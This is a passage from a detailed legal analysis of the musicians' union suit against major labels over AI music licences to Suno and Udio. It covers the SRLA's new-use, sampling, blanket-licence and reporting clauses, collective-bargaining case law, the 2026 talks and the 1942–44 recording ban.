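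Even if the streaming rate applied, the label would owe money only on what it receives. When a Suno subscriber puts a generated track on Spotify, the royalties would normally go to the subscriber, so Warner would earn nothing from the stream and owe nothing on it. Udio's planned app, Starstruck, would by contrast keep songs inside the app, and the rights holder would own them and earn royalties. If a label received $10 million from streaming, all of it from the United States, the minimum would apply and the label would owe $50,000. That money would go to the union's affiliated funds, not to the players on a particular track.

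Using a track in a film could lead to a larger payment. If a studio licensed an AI track that included part of an SRLA recording, the usual new-use rule would give everyone who played on the original a film wage. Starstruck users can't export their tracks to a film, but a label that owned one could presumably license it. But if the track contained none of the original sound, the film wouldn't be using a recording that anyone had played on.

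These rates depend on what someone does with a track after an AI model generates it. They don't set a price for the labels' licences to Suno and Udio, which are the subject of the lawsuit. The AFM also hasn't identified a film or stream that includes an SRLA recording in this way.

### Using one record in another

Article 20 covers the use of a record in another record. Unlike Article 21(a), it doesn't take its price from a different AFM contract. The label pays the original musicians what the SRLA would require if the old record were a new recording. At current rates, that is $557.09 for each ordinary player, made up of the $488.29 session wage and $68.80 for the pension fund, with no health contribution.

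The American Federation of Musicians' guide for employers calls this "new product". In its example, a label that re-releases an old track with an added string section has to pay the original players again.

A label owes nothing under Article 20 if the new record has the same content as the old one and serves the same purpose. The label can remix or remaster the music, or add a translation into another language, without losing this exemption. But the remix must be of "the identical content", such as a version with louder drums. Universal might argue that Udio's Remix mode is exempt because it makes remixes, but turning a country song into reggae changes the content.

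The union would have more trouble showing that the old record is *in* the new one. An AI track is a digital audio file, so it counts as a record under the SRLA, but training on a recording doesn't put that recording into every later output. Udio's Cover mode probably wouldn't qualify either, because it performs a song's words and music in another artist's style. That reuses the composition, which AFM contracts don't cover. Remix again comes closest, if the output keeps some of the original sound.

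Article 20 applies "except as specifically provided" elsewhere in the SRLA, so the sampling fees would probably apply to an output that borrowed a short passage. Article 20 could apply to an output built on the whole recording. For a track with five session musicians, the sampling fee is $400 and the Article 20 payment is at least $2,785.45.

Neither the amended complaint nor Warner's July letter mentions Article 20, and press reports of the later briefs don't either. To use it, the AFM would have to argue that an AI track is an ordinary record, although it has already pleaded that the SRLA doesn't cover AI. Federal procedure allows a plaintiff to plead alternative claims that are inconsistent, so the union could add a claim under Article 20 if Judge Ramos let it amend its complaint again.

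### The 2023 clause on blanket licences

A blanket licence covers all or much of a label's catalogue and lets the licensee choose what to use. In 2023 the AFM and the labels agreed on a rate for blanket licences for "any non-traditional use". The label pays 0.36% of its worldwide receipts, but no more than 0.55% of its US receipts. The clause also waives other new-use claims.

Of all the provisions in the SRLA, this one looks most like the Suno and Udio deals. Yet the American Federation of Musicians doesn't mention it in the amended complaint. Warner Music Group listed the rates for video games, internet synchronisation and mobile apps in its letter, but didn't mention this provision. Press reports of Universal's August motion and the union's September brief don't mention it either.

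The labels have agreed to nearly the same clause with SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents singers on recordings. SAG-AFTRA's *Sound Recordings Code MOA* uses the same percentages and applies to a licence for "an entire (or a significant portion of) a Company's catalog" if the licensee can use the music at its own discretion.

The AI deals seem to have roughly that form. The AFM alleges that the labels licensed "a substantial part of their catalogs", and a developer that trains on a large collection doesn't ask the label's permission song by song. It is less clear whether AI is a "non-traditional use".

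#### The case against

Paragraph 21(c) of the 2017 text limits non-traditional uses to chips in products, consumers' online pictures and videos, and new-media programmes. It also excludes any use that is "otherwise a phonograph record or a video game".

The closest match on the list is consumers' online videos, whose inclusion explains why the union's guide gives TikTok as its example of a blanket licence. But Suno's and Udio's main product is audio. A generated track also counts as a record, so the exclusion seems to rule it out. Training fits the list even less well, since it involves neither consumers nor pictures.

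Warner would also have trouble invoking the clause after telling the judge in July that no AFM agreement "contemplates compensation" for licensing content to train AI models. Warner says AI music services didn't exist in March 2023, when the parties wrote the clause. If so, the parties probably didn't mean to set a rate for them.

#### The case in favour

The best textual argument for including AI comes from paragraph 21(g), on foreign licences, which refers to "any non-traditional use provided for in paragraphs 21(c) and 21(e)". Paragraph 21(e) sets the rate for mobile apps, so at least in 2017 the parties used "non-traditional use" for apps as well as for the three items in 21(c).

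That matters because Starstruck is a mobile app. The mobile rate's exception for music players shouldn't exclude it, since its main purpose is to make new tracks. A catalogue licence for the app could therefore be a blanket licence for a non-traditional use, even though users aren't setting music to pictures. Training is less clearly covered because the developer does it before anyone opens the app, but a label could describe it as necessary to provide the service.

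The AFM could reply that 21(g) uses the term loosely and that 21(c) contains the actual definition. It could also argue that Starstruck's licence isn't a blanket one if it covers only artists who opt in. The ordinary mobile rate of 3% of the label's revenue might then apply. Oddly, though, if enough artists joined for the licence to cover a significant part of the catalogue, the musicians' percentage would fall to less than an eighth of what it had been.

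The clause probably doesn't cover a licence to train a model, but it could plausibly cover a licence for an app like Starstruck.

The waiver may help the union in a different way, as weak evidence that the parties didn't assume an unpriced catalogue licence would be free without the clause. The labels had little reason to ask for a waiver of other new-use claims unless they thought the union might bring them over catalogue deals. But companies often ask for waivers of claims they consider baseless.

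### What each reading would pay

Suppose an AI licence brings a label $100 million worldwide, half of it from the United States. Under the blanket clause, the label would owe the smaller of 0.36% of the total ($360,000) and 0.55% of the $50 million in US receipts ($275,000), so it would pay $275,000.

The cap lowers the payment whenever the United States accounts for less than about 65% of receipts. If the US share were 20%, the label would owe $110,000. So musicians' funds would receive less from an AI service that earned more of its money abroad, even if its total revenue stayed the same.

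At the 3% rate for single non-traditional licences, the same $100 million would produce $3 million, nearly eleven times as much. This assumes all the revenue comes from a licence for use in the United States or Canada. The SRLA limits the payment to $3,500 for a non-traditional use entirely outside those countries. A worldwide service doesn't meet that description, but a label might try to divide its licence by territory. If it succeeded, and half the revenue came from the US, it would owe $1.5 million on that half and at most $3,500 for each foreign use.

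What a label owes could also depend on the definition of receipts. In the SRLA's streaming provisions, receipts include advances and guarantees that the service hasn't yet earned back, but generally not fees for digitising or supplying the recordings. If the blanket clause uses the same definition, a label could reduce what it owes by describing part of an AI company's payment as such a fee.

Sampling fees and Article 20 payments depend on how many recordings the licence covers. The table is based on an assumed 10,000 recordings with five session musicians on each. It counts the licence as a single use of each recording and excludes extra pay for leaders.

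| Reading | Payment on the invented licence | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| No existing rate applies, and the labels are right about Article 21(a) | Nothing | Nobody |
| Blanket licence clause | $275,000 | Funds |
| 3% rate for single non-traditional or mobile licences | $3 million | Special Payments Fund and Music Performance Trust Fund |
| Sampling, with one sample from each recording | $4 million | Players the Special Payments Fund can identify |
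| Article 20 | About $27.9 million | The musicians on each recording |

The labels would do best if no rate applied. If the court rejected that position, the blanket clause would be an attractive fallback, because it is by far the cheapest alternative and its waiver might block a claim for full wages. But to rely on it, the labels would have to accept that the SRLA already sets a rate for AI licences. Because the AFM says the labels have paid the musicians nothing, accepting this would come close to admitting a breach.

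Citing the clause would undermine the labels' claim that the contract requires no payment, and so might help the union's case survive the motions to dismiss. But the union has its own reasons not to mention it. The $275,000 in the example comes to $5.50 for each musician on each recording, and the players wouldn't receive it directly. Article 20 or the sampling provisions would pay much more, but they are hard to apply to training, which is the one use of Warner's recordings that Suno has confirmed.

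## Did the labels have to tell the union what they licensed?

In its amended complaint, the American Federation of Musicians also alleges that Universal and Warner have not told it which recordings they licensed, when those recordings were released, which artists worked on them or the dates of the licences. The labels' press releases named the AI companies and gave a rough date for each deal, but did not list any song titles.

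### The notice rule

The rule is in the last sentence of Article 21(a). "In order to effect such a 'new use'", a label "must first provide" the union with the identity of the records and their intended use. It does this on a form called Exhibit F, which is in the contract text published by the American Federation of Musicians. The label fills in:

- the title, artist and release date of each recording
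- the intended use, with boxes for a record, a film, a multimedia project, a commercial and "Other"
- the date of the licence and the licensee's name and contact details

The form has no space for the licence fee. A label can instead send a redacted copy of the licence, as long as it contains the same information. A label can therefore comply with the notice rule without revealing what it was paid, although Warner warned the judge that discovery would touch on sensitive AI licensing terms.

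For an AI licence, the label would tick "Other" and describe the medium and the project. The box suggests that the parties expected uses they hadn't listed, but this supports the union only slightly. "Other" would be useful even if labels had to report only uses with a price, because television, for which the AFM has long had contracts, has no box either.

### Warner's argument and the union's reply

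Warner Music Group argued in its July letter that a label has to give notice of a new use only if it is "compensable under a separate AFM agreement that supplies a rate". Warner said it had nothing to report because no AFM agreement covers AI. It argued that any other reading would produce "absurd results, obligating notification of every licensing arrangement, covered or not".

Warner's limit to uses with a rate does not appear in the sentence. Its best textual support is the word "such" in "such a new use", which refers back to the payment rule. If that rule covers only uses with a rate, the notice requirement might too. Warner could also argue that notice is meant to let the union collect money, so it is pointless when no money is due.

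But the contract defines "new use" elsewhere. The standard assumption agreement for licensees describes a new use as one "for a purpose not covered" by the SRLA. In a 2011 side letter, the union and the labels described it as the use of a record in "another medium" and mentioned the reporting requirements separately from the payments. Neither description depends on a price. Both sides agree that AI is a purpose the SRLA doesn't cover, so the labels' AI licences seem to fit the definition.

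The AFM replied in September that the notice requirement stands on its own. According to Music Business Worldwide, it wrote that on the labels' reading, a company's failure to give notice "would shield it from liability for that very failure". This doesn't quite answer Warner's July argument that the duty depends on whether a rate exists, not on whether the label filed a form. It would be a good answer to the argument that a label hasn't "effected" a new use until it files the form. The labels may have argued that in their August briefs, but press reports don't mention it.

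The union could object that, on Warner's reading, the label decides for itself whether another AFM agreement covers a use. If the label decides that none does, it tells the union nothing, and the union may never learn that there was a licence to argue about. Warner itself says that the video game and foreign rates came out of such arguments.

### Is notice of every licence absurd?

The contract already requires something very close to what Warner called absurd. Under Article 24(b) of the 2017 text, a label has 60 days to report "each sale, assignment, lease, license or other transfer of title" of a covered recording to the union, the Special Payments Fund and, for records, the Music Performance Trust Fund. The report must identify the recording, the intended use, the date and the licensee. The duty covers recordings made under any SRLA since January 1954, whether or not another AFM agreement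 sets a price.

The article seems to cover AI licences, though a label might object that they don't transfer title. Licences rarely do, so if a transfer were required, the word "license" would apply to almost nothing. The article also requires the name of each "licensee".

The special rates in Article 21 confirm that Article 24(b) applies to licences for new uses. For video games, non-traditional uses and low-fee film and television licences, the parties agreed on separate reports that "replace the reporting requirements set forth in paragraph 24(b)". The word "replace" makes sense only if labels would otherwise have to report those licences under Article 24(b).

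| | Article 21(a) | Article 24(b) | Special-rate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label must report | A new use | Each licence of a covered recording | Game, non-traditional and low-fee film and television licences |
| When | Before the use | Within 60 days | Every quarter |
| Does the label report the money? | No | No | Yes |
| Who receives the report | The union | The union and the two funds | The union and, in most cases, one or more funds |

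A label that licenses a song to a video podcast for $500 therefore has to report the title, the artist, the podcast and the revenue. On Warner's reading, the same label could license thousands of recordings to an AI company without reporting any of them.

One of the two limits in the rest of Article 24 exempts labels from reporting certain licences for use in another record, where they owe the funds nothing because the recording dates from before 1964 or the payment period has run out. So the parties considered whether a label should report a licence that produces no payment, and they excused it only in this case. The exemption would not cover a licence for a purpose outside the SRLA.

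The second limit is more useful to the labels. An "inadvertent failure" to comply with Article 24 is not a breach if the label corrects it promptly after the union or one of the funds gives notice. If the labels granted the AI licences on the days they announced them, Universal's report on Udio was due by December 28, 2025, and Warner's reports on Udio and Suno were due by January 18 and January 24, 2026. A label could say it overlooked those deadlines, but it would have trouble saying so now, months after the union sued over the missing information, especially while arguing that it never had to provide it.

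The article also mistakenly refers the label to Exhibit D for the reporting form, but Exhibit D is a side letter on low-budget recordings. The right form is clearly Exhibit F, since its heading covers "transfers of the right to use sound recordings" and its first line cites both Article 21 and Article 24.

The union would have to show that the March 2023 memorandum left Article 24(b) in force, but there are signs that it did. In July 2026, the union described Exhibit F in terms that match the 2017 form, including its coverage of licences and other transfers. Warner's letter also links to the 2017 text, which contains the duty Warner called absurd.

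### The article nobody cites

The union doesn't cite Article 24 in its complaint, and Warner didn't cite it in its letter. Press reports of the later briefs don't mention it either. The union relies on Article 21 and Exhibit F, as it did in the original complaint it filed in June.

The omission is strange because Article 24 may suit the facts better. Exhibit F distinguishes a new use "by the signatory Company" from a licence for somebody else to use a recording. The deals with Suno and Udio are licences, which Article 24(b) explicitly covers. Under Article 21(a), the union first has to show that licensing a recording for AI counts as a new use by the label. It probably can, but it wouldn't need to under Article 24(b).

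Article 24(b) may still help the union even if it doesn't amend its complaint. Judge Ramos has to read the notice sentence in the context of the whole contract, and the article shows that the union's reading isn't absurd.

It is less certain that the AFM can use Article 24 as a separate ground for its claim. In *Johnson v. City of Shelby* (2014), police officers who said a city had fired them for exposing an official's crimes lost in the lower courts because they hadn't named the right statute. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts can't dismiss a complaint for stating its legal theory imperfectly. The AFM has pleaded the relevant facts, and it asks for a declaration that the labels withheld information required "under the SRLA", without limiting that request to Article 21. But judges in New York often expect a plaintiff in a contract case to identify the terms the defendant broke.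 It would be safer for the AFM to ask for permission to add Article 24.

The union has another possible argument under Article 6, which requires a label to "respond promptly to reasonable requests" for information about how it is carrying out the contract. The union alleges that the labels "refused" to provide the information, but its complaint doesn't cite Article 6 or describe a particular request. The union also alleged a refusal in the charge it filed with the NLRB in July, but under labour law.

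### If the payment claim fails

The notice claim could survive even if Judge Ramos decides that the labels owe nothing for AI use. A label can fill in Exhibit F without knowing what a musician would earn for making training data, so the notice claim looks like the stronger half of the union's case.

This claim is also worth much less money. If the labels owed the musicians nothing, the union would struggle to show that the missing forms cost its members anything. A court might award a token sum, or only declare that the labels broke the contract.

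The union asks the court to declare that the labels should have provided the information, and to grant any other relief it thinks proper. It has not specifically asked for an order making the labels hand over the list. The labels would probably comply with a clear ruling, and the court could order them to if they didn't. The claim would also give the union a reason to ask for the licences in discovery, which is now on hold. The labels could argue, though, that the fees are irrelevant to a dispute about notice.

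The labels could end most of this part of the dispute by sending the union the list. But the list would show how many of the union members' recordings they had licensed, which would help the union calculate how much it thinks they owe.

### From a list of songs to a list of players

Listing the recordings should not be very hard. Warner chose the music it gave to Suno, and Universal and Sony listed 60,202 recordings in an exhibit to their second suit against Suno, according to PayAuthors. Exhibit F has room for only a handful of titles, but it includes an instruction to attach more pages if necessary, so one form with a spreadsheet attached would cover a whole catalogue.

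The label would then have to decide which of those recordings the SRLA covers, since a large catalogue also includes foreign sessions and records acquired from companies that never signed the contract. The label could avoid much of this sorting by sending the full list and letting the union look for its members' work.

Identifying the musicians on a recording is the hard part, and Exhibit F would not do it. The union describes the form as requiring the names of the artists on a recording, and elsewhere in the complaint refers to artists who "appeared or worked on" one. But the form has only a column headed "Artist(s)", between the title and the release date. That most likely means the act on the cover, so a label could write "Aretha Franklin" and leave out everyone who played behind her.

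The names of the others are on the session reports, if those have survived. One song may need several reports, because a rhythm section might record the basic track in one session and a string section might add to it weeks later. Arrangers and copyists are owed new-use payments too. The title on an old report may differ from the title on the finished record. Somebody who was 25 at a session in 1954 would be 97 now, so many payments for older records would have to go to heirs.

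If one clerk needed 15 minutes to find everyone who worked on a recording, a list of 10,000 recordings would take 2,500 hours, or somewhat more than a year of full-time work. A list of 60,202 would take about seven and a half years. The 15-minute figure is a guess, and a team with good digital records could be much faster, but companies of this size could clearly do the job.

In a 2017 side letter, the labels and the union set up a committee to discuss the union's proposal that labels supply data naming every musician on a new release and the instruments each played. The committee was also to consider session reports, Universal's system for tracking sessions, and the information labels give the union about new-use licences.

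How much the musicians' names matter depends on how the musicians are to be paid. Calculating a percentage payment into the funds would require only the label's revenue from covered recordings, but applying the general rule in Article 21(a) requires knowing who worked on each recording.

### What credit could mean

The AFM opens its complaint by accusing the labels of licensing recordings "without compensation or credit". The complaint doesn't cite any clause that requires credit for a new use, and Article 21 doesn't mention credit. Exhibit F doesn't credit musicians publicly, because it is a private report to the union. The accusation about credit is better understood as a grievance than as a legal claim. The union is now seeking "transparent credit" in the next contract, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation.

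An album sleeve lists the bass player next to the songs she played on, but a trained model has no obvious equivalent. An AI company could publish the names of everyone who played on the recordings it used in training. With 10,000 recordings and five session musicians on each, that list would have 50,000 entries, many of them for the same busy players. It would give musicians a public record that the company had used their work, but it probably wouldn't bring anyone another job.

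Credit on each generated song would mean more to listeners, but the company would have to know whose playing had shaped it. Udio apparently can't trace this beyond the song the user picks, so its planned Remix mode is the easiest case. If a user turns a country record into reggae, the app could name the original fiddle player, provided the label had looked up who it was.

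## Would a ruling for the union intrude on collective bargaining?

The AFM sued while negotiating the next SRLA with the same companies, and pay for AI use was a main subject of the talks. In its July letter, Warner Music Group called the suit an attempt to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". It argued that a judge who ruled for the union would have to set rates and terms that the union was still bargaining for.

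Warner is relying on a well-established principle of US labour law that a court can enforce a labour contract but can't write one. The two sides disagree about which of these the AFM is asking the court to do.

### The case law

The leading case is *H.K. Porter v. NLRB* (1970), which Warner doesn't cite. A steelworkers' union wanted a company to deduct union dues from wages. The company refused for years, and the NLRB concluded that it was doing so only to avoid reaching any agreement. The NLRB ordered the company to accept the deduction, but the Supreme Court reversed. The Court held that the NLRB could make the two sides negotiate, but that the law leaves the result to them, "without any official compulsion over the actual terms of the contract".

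The Danville union in *H.K. Porter* had no contract clause on dues and was asking for one. The AFM wants a court to apply an existing clause, under which the labels "shall pay" for new uses. *H.K. Porter* would be a serious obstacle if the AFM had asked Judge Ramos to put an AI rate into the next SRLA, but it has not.

The four cases that Warner does cite are further from this dispute:

- *Catholic High School Association v. Culvert* (1985) was about whether New York's labour board could oversee relations between Catholic schools and their lay teachers. The Second Circuit did say that the government can't make parties agree on specific terms. But it was explaining why state oversight would not intrude much on religion, and it let the board go ahead.
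- In *Bartenders v. Howard Johnson* (1976), an appeals court in California considered whether a company had to follow the terms of a labour contract that it had not itself agreed to. Universal, Warner Records and Atlantic are all signatories to the SRLA, according to the union.
- *Candid Productions*, the case about television rights to skating, involved a promise to negotiate. It would help the labels if Article 21(a) promised only talks about new uses, but the clause doesn't mention talks.
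- *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) was an antitrust case about whether a telephone company had to share its network with rivals. The Supreme Court wrote that such sharing would require "antitrust courts to act as central planners". Warner's quotation leaves out the word "antitrust", which makes the remark look more general than it was.

The Supreme Court drew a more useful distinction in an older railway case, *Elgin, Joliet & Eastern Railway v. Burley* (1945). It separated disputes over making a labour agreement from disputes over what an existing one means. Disputes over making an agreement are about gaining future rights, the Court said, not the "assertion of rights claimed to have vested in the past". The statute in that case applies to railways and airlines, so it doesn't govern the AFM's suit, but labour lawyers use the same distinction elsewhere. The AFM claims that the labels owed money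 on licences they granted in 2025, so its suit is about enforcing an existing agreement, whether or not the claim is right.

### The union's reply

In its September brief, the AFM told the court it was asking only to "enforce what the parties wrote", Music Business Worldwide reported. In its July letters, the union went further and said the parties had already bargained over unforeseen uses in 1999. On that view, the labels' reading would "swallow the bargain", as Complete Music Update quoted the union.

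In *Textile Workers v. Lincoln Mills* (1957), the Supreme Court confirmed that enforcing labour contracts is a job for federal courts. The union had sued under Section 301 because an employer refused to arbitrate grievances as their contract required. The Court also told federal judges to develop a body of law for such cases.

The union also argues that ongoing talks don't stop it from enforcing the current contract, according to Music Business Worldwide. The union is clearly right. Suppose a factory's labour contract promises $50 an hour for overtime and the employer pays nothing. The workers can sue for the $50 even if the overtime rate is the main subject of the next negotiation. Otherwise an employer could stop paying whenever a contract came up for renewal.

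Most unions would have taken a dispute like this to an arbitrator. Arbitrators usually know the industry, and the Supreme Court has let them draw on industry customs as well as the words of the contract. The AFM didn't have that option under the SRLA. The contract's joint committee can discuss problems but can't decide them, and the NLRB can't award damages for a breach of contract alone. The AFM told Judge Ramos that it was therefore "compelled to come to court".

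Warner agrees with most of this. In a footnote to its letter, it says that "this contractual interpretation matter" comes to the court because there is no arbitration. That is hard to reconcile with the main text, where Warner describes the suit as an attempt to create new obligations.

"Compelled" is an exaggeration about the timing. In New York, a union generally has six years to sue an employer for breaking a labour contract, so the AFM could have finished bargaining first. It probably sued in June partly to gain leverage, but a plaintiff is allowed to enforce a contract when it suits it to do so.

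### Where enforcing ends and setting terms begins

Some of what the AFM wants is plain contract enforcement. The judge needs only the contract to decide whether the labels should have identified the recordings and whether "shall pay" covers AI licences. Even if the ruling surprised one side, the judge would still be interpreting terms that both sides signed.

Damages are more difficult. If the sampling fees or another existing rate fits, the court would apply a number the parties have already agreed on. Otherwise, a judge or jury would have to choose a method and a figure. Warner's objection is strong here because the union and the labels have to make the same choices in their talks.

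Even so, an award of damages would cover licences that the labels have already granted, not set a term of the next contract. A court could limit the award to a fixed period, such as the nine months from Universal's deal with Udio to the end of July 2026, and the parties could then agree on a different rate for the future. The order in *H.K. Porter*, by contrast, would have put the dues clause into the company's contract from then on.

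The figure would still affect the talks. A union that had won 3% in court would be reluctant to accept 1% from the same companies a month later. Universal told the court that dismissing the case would clear the way for the two sides to resolve the matter in bargaining. But a dismissal would also weaken the union's position in those talks, because the labels could then treat any payment for AI as a concession.

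Warner's objection is therefore a better argument about the remedy than about whether the case should continue. Judge Ramos can rule on the motions without choosing a number, and resolving the notice claim will never require one.

### The 2026 talks

On December 1, 2025, six days after Warner announced its deal with Suno, the union's magazine published an article saying that AI would be a centrepiece of the coming negotiations. Warner quotes the article in its letter.

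The first round took place in Los Angeles on January 13–15, 2026, according to the American Federation of Musicians. The SRLA expired on January 31 without a replacement. On February 4 the parties extended the rates to July 31, according to the union's Toronto branch. The extension seems to have covered the whole contract, since *Sound Recording* (2026), the union's form for employers that sign up for a single project, describes the SRLA itself as "extended through July 31, 2026".

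The second round began in New York on March 10, and the union held a rally in Times Square the next day. Elsila (2026) reported in *Musicians Take On A.I* that a brass group played under a union contract and that the crowd included Representative Jerry Nadler and leaders of the actors' and writers' unions. The slogan was "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" In *Stop A.I. Theft*, a petition to the labels, the union's communications director, Antoinette Follett, called two goals "non-negotiable": protection from AI, and better wages, healthcare and retirement benefits.

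Elsila also said the union thinks musicians have leverage if they can collectively keep their work out of the training data, because AI companies need enormous numbers of recordings. That leverage applies mainly to sessions they haven't played yet, since the labels own the existing records and have already licensed some of them. A ruling for the union on Article 21(a) would give it leverage over the old catalogue that it can't get by refusing to work, which helps explain why both sides care so much about the suit.

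According to Warner's lawyer, the union and the labels had exchanged proposals on AI pay by the July court conference. They had scheduled more sessions for the week of August 3, just after the extension ended and the same week that Universal filed its motion to dismiss.

The union launched its "Human Made, Human Paid" campaign on October 20, two weeks before the talks were due to resume on November 3. As of early December, neither side had announced a tentative agreement, and there was no public account of the November sessions.

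### Consent, credit and compensation

*AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) describes the campaign's three demands, which only partly overlap with the lawsuit.

| Demand | What the union wants in the next contract | What the lawsuit could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A right to approve or refuse the use of recordings for AI training or for clones of a musician's playing | Nothing |
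| Credit | Attribution whenever a musician's recordings serve as training data or as input to a model | At most, a private list of recordings for the union |
| Compensation | A direct share of AI revenue, licence fees and residuals | Damages for the licences to Suno and Udio |

Consent would be the biggest change and the hardest demand to put into practice. The SRLA now lets a label license a recording without asking the people who played on it. If 40 string players worked on a track and one refused, the contract would need a rule for whether the label could license the track anyway. A veto would let one player block income for the other 39, as well as for the singer and the label. A majority vote would be more workable, but the label would still have to find everybody, including players from sessions decades ago.

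The demand for a share of revenue also goes beyond the general rule in Article 21(a), which pays a wage instead.

On its campaign website, the AFM says it is "not here to fight technology or tools for music creation" and presents the lawsuit and the bargaining as two parts of one strategy. That is a sensible way to campaign, but Warner could cite it as evidence that the union is using the suit to influence the talks.

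### The labels' public position

Universal has been conciliatory in public. A spokesperson told Music Business Worldwide in August that the AFM "chose this route" during negotiations, and that Universal would keep working to resolve any issues in those talks. The company also said it expected its "strong working relationship" with the union to continue. It described its AI licences as a way to make sure artists and songwriters are paid, but did not say what session musicians would get.

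Warner has made its case mainly in court, where it says the musicians' right to negotiate for AI payments "remains intact". Both companies are thus open to discussing payment under the next contract but deny that they owe anything under the current one, and those positions are consistent. Neither company has publicly offered a rate, so outsiders can't tell how close the two sides are to a deal.

### Withdrawn proposals

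Under the March 2023 memorandum, if the union or the labels made a proposal in that year's talks and then withdrew it, nobody may cite it as evidence of what the contract means.

Suppose the AFM had asked for a clause on machine learning in 2023 and then dropped the request. The rule would stop the labels from arguing that a union doesn't ask for something it already has. Likewise, if the labels had asked to exclude future technologies from Article 21(a) and then given up, the union couldn't argue that they must have thought the article covered those technologies.

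A rule like this makes bargaining easier because each side can ask for clearer wording without weakening its position in a later lawsuit. It also counts against Warner's reliance on the union's current demands, because the parties recognised in 2023 that a failed proposal can be a poor guide to what a contract already says.

The rule doesn't, however, apply to proposals that the parties accepted in 2023, such as the clause on blanket licences. It also doesn't cover the 1999 negotiations, on which the union relies, or the union's public statements in 2026, which Warner has quoted. The parties could write a similar rule for the 2026 proposals into the next memorandum.

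### What stays in force after a labour contract expires

When a US labour contract expires, most of its terms continue until the two sides reach a new agreement or a genuine deadlock. This is because, under *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), an employer that changes pay or other important conditions on its own during negotiations breaks its legal duty to bargain. After a deadlock, the employer can generally put its last offer into effect.

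For example, before singers voted in 2024 on a new contract with the same labels, their union told them that the old contract would stay in effect if they rejected the new one, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved* (2024).

However, a term that continues only because the law requires it is no longer a contract promise. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Litton Financial Printing v. NLRB* (1991), when it ruled against a union that wanted to arbitrate a printing company's layoffs under a labour contract that had expired nearly a year before them. An expired contract still governs events from while it was in force and rights workers already earned under it, but generally not new disputes.

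This helps the AFM's main claim. Any duty to pay for the 2025 licences, or to report them, arose while the SRLA was in force, so the labels can't escape it by letting the agreement expire.

It is less certain that the union can sue over licences signed after July 31. Universal signed its agreement with ElevenLabs nearly six weeks after the announced extension ended. If that agreement involves a new use and the SRLA had lapsed, the union might have to take its complaint to the NLRB instead of suing under Section 301. If the parties have agreed to keep the whole contract going during the talks, the union could still sue. The session rates remain in force for now, but that doesn't settle whether every other clause is still contractually binding.

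Continuing revenue raises a similar problem. Suno released v6 in September 2026 under a licence that Warner granted in 2025. The union would say that the right to payment dates from the licence. A label could argue that each later product is a separate use and that uses after July fall outside the contract. The union's position seems stronger, at least for uses that the original licence allowed, because the label gave permission while the SRLA was in force.

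### How a new contract could affect the 2025 deals

A new SRLA would end the lawsuit only if the parties agreed that it did. They might well agree, because the labels are unlikely to pay for future AI use while a claim over past use remains open. The union has traded away past claims before, in the 2011 and 2017 side letters on licensing.

Such a trade could move money from one group of musicians to another. If the union gave up the 2025 claims in return for higher session wages, the people who play on future records would benefit. A violinist who retired in 1995 might be on hundreds of licensed tracks and get nothing from the raise.

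The parties could also make the new terms retroactive. The singers' union and the major labels did this in April 2024, when they reached an agreement covering the period from January 1, 2021 (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). A new SRLA that started when the old one was originally due to end would run from February 1, 2026. It would not cover money that the AI companies paid on signing in October and November 2025, unless the parties chose an earlier date for AI payments or applied the new rate to all revenue from existing licences.

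The start date could matter as much as the rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company paid a label $50 million on signing in November 2025 and pays $10 million a year after that. A 2% rate on revenue from February 2026 would give the musicians' side $1 million over five years. A 1% rate would produce the same $1 million if it also covered the payment on signing.

If the new contract set an AI rate but did not settle the lawsuit, the AFM could offer that rate as evidence of a reasonable price for the 2025 licences. This would make the court's job easier, since it could start from a figure the same parties had negotiated. The labels would probably anticipate this and insist on a clause saying the new rate has no bearing on earlier deals.

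## How have unions settled pay for earlier new uses and for AI?

The AFM and the record companies have fought over pay for new technology since the 1940s, and most of those fights ended in a negotiated agreement, sometimes after a strike or a lawsuit. The labels cite that history as a reason to settle AI pay in the current talks. The union says the same history shows that the parties have long disputed what their contracts cover.

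### The recording ban of 1942–44

By 1942, radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of live bands, and the musicians on those records earned nothing extra. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes the AFM's president, James Petrillo, as saying that in no other trade does "the workman create the machine which destroys him". The union had tried labelling records for home use only, but in 1940 the Second Circuit ruled, in a case about the bandleader Paul Whiteman's records, that stations could broadcast any record they had bought. Mars attributes the ruling to the Supreme Court, which in fact declined to review it. Musicians had no property right they could enforce, so the union's main weapon was to stop recording.

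Petrillo ordered members to stop recording on August 1, 1942. They could still play live on the radio and make records for the armed forces. In February 1943 the union proposed a fixed royalty on each record, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control.

The companies had stockpiled only enough new recordings to last about six months, according to DownBeat (2022), and then turned to their old ones. Columbia reissued a 1939 record with Frank Sinatra that had sold fewer than 8,000 copies, and it became his first million-seller. During a recording ban, a label can still make money from records it already owns, which is a bigger problem for the union now that AI companies want to license those records.

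The government couldn't end the ban either. A court dismissed the Justice Department's antitrust case because the ban was part of a labour dispute. The AFM then told the National War Labor Board that it was not a labour dispute, changing its position between cases, as the labels have also done. The board ordered the musicians back to work, but Petrillo ignored the order and a personal request from President Roosevelt.

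Decca, which depended on record sales, gave in first, in September 1943. Victor and Columbia, whose parent companies also had profitable radio networks, held out until November 11, 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

The union could try to divide the companies again, but Article 17 of the 2017 contract lets signatories claim any better terms the AFM gives another record company. A low AI rate meant to tempt one label would therefore be available to all the signatories.

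### Where the royalties went

The companies agreed to pay a fee on each record into a "special fund" run by the union. The fees started at a quarter of a cent, according to Motion Picture Herald (1944). At that lowest rate, a record that sold a million copies produced $2,500. Over its life, the fund collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians an average of about $100 each. Much of the money paid for free concerts in places like parks, schools and hospitals.

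The royalties didn't go to the musicians who played on the records. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), from the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, argues that the campaign became a war against recording musicians, who lost millions of dollars in wages during the ban.

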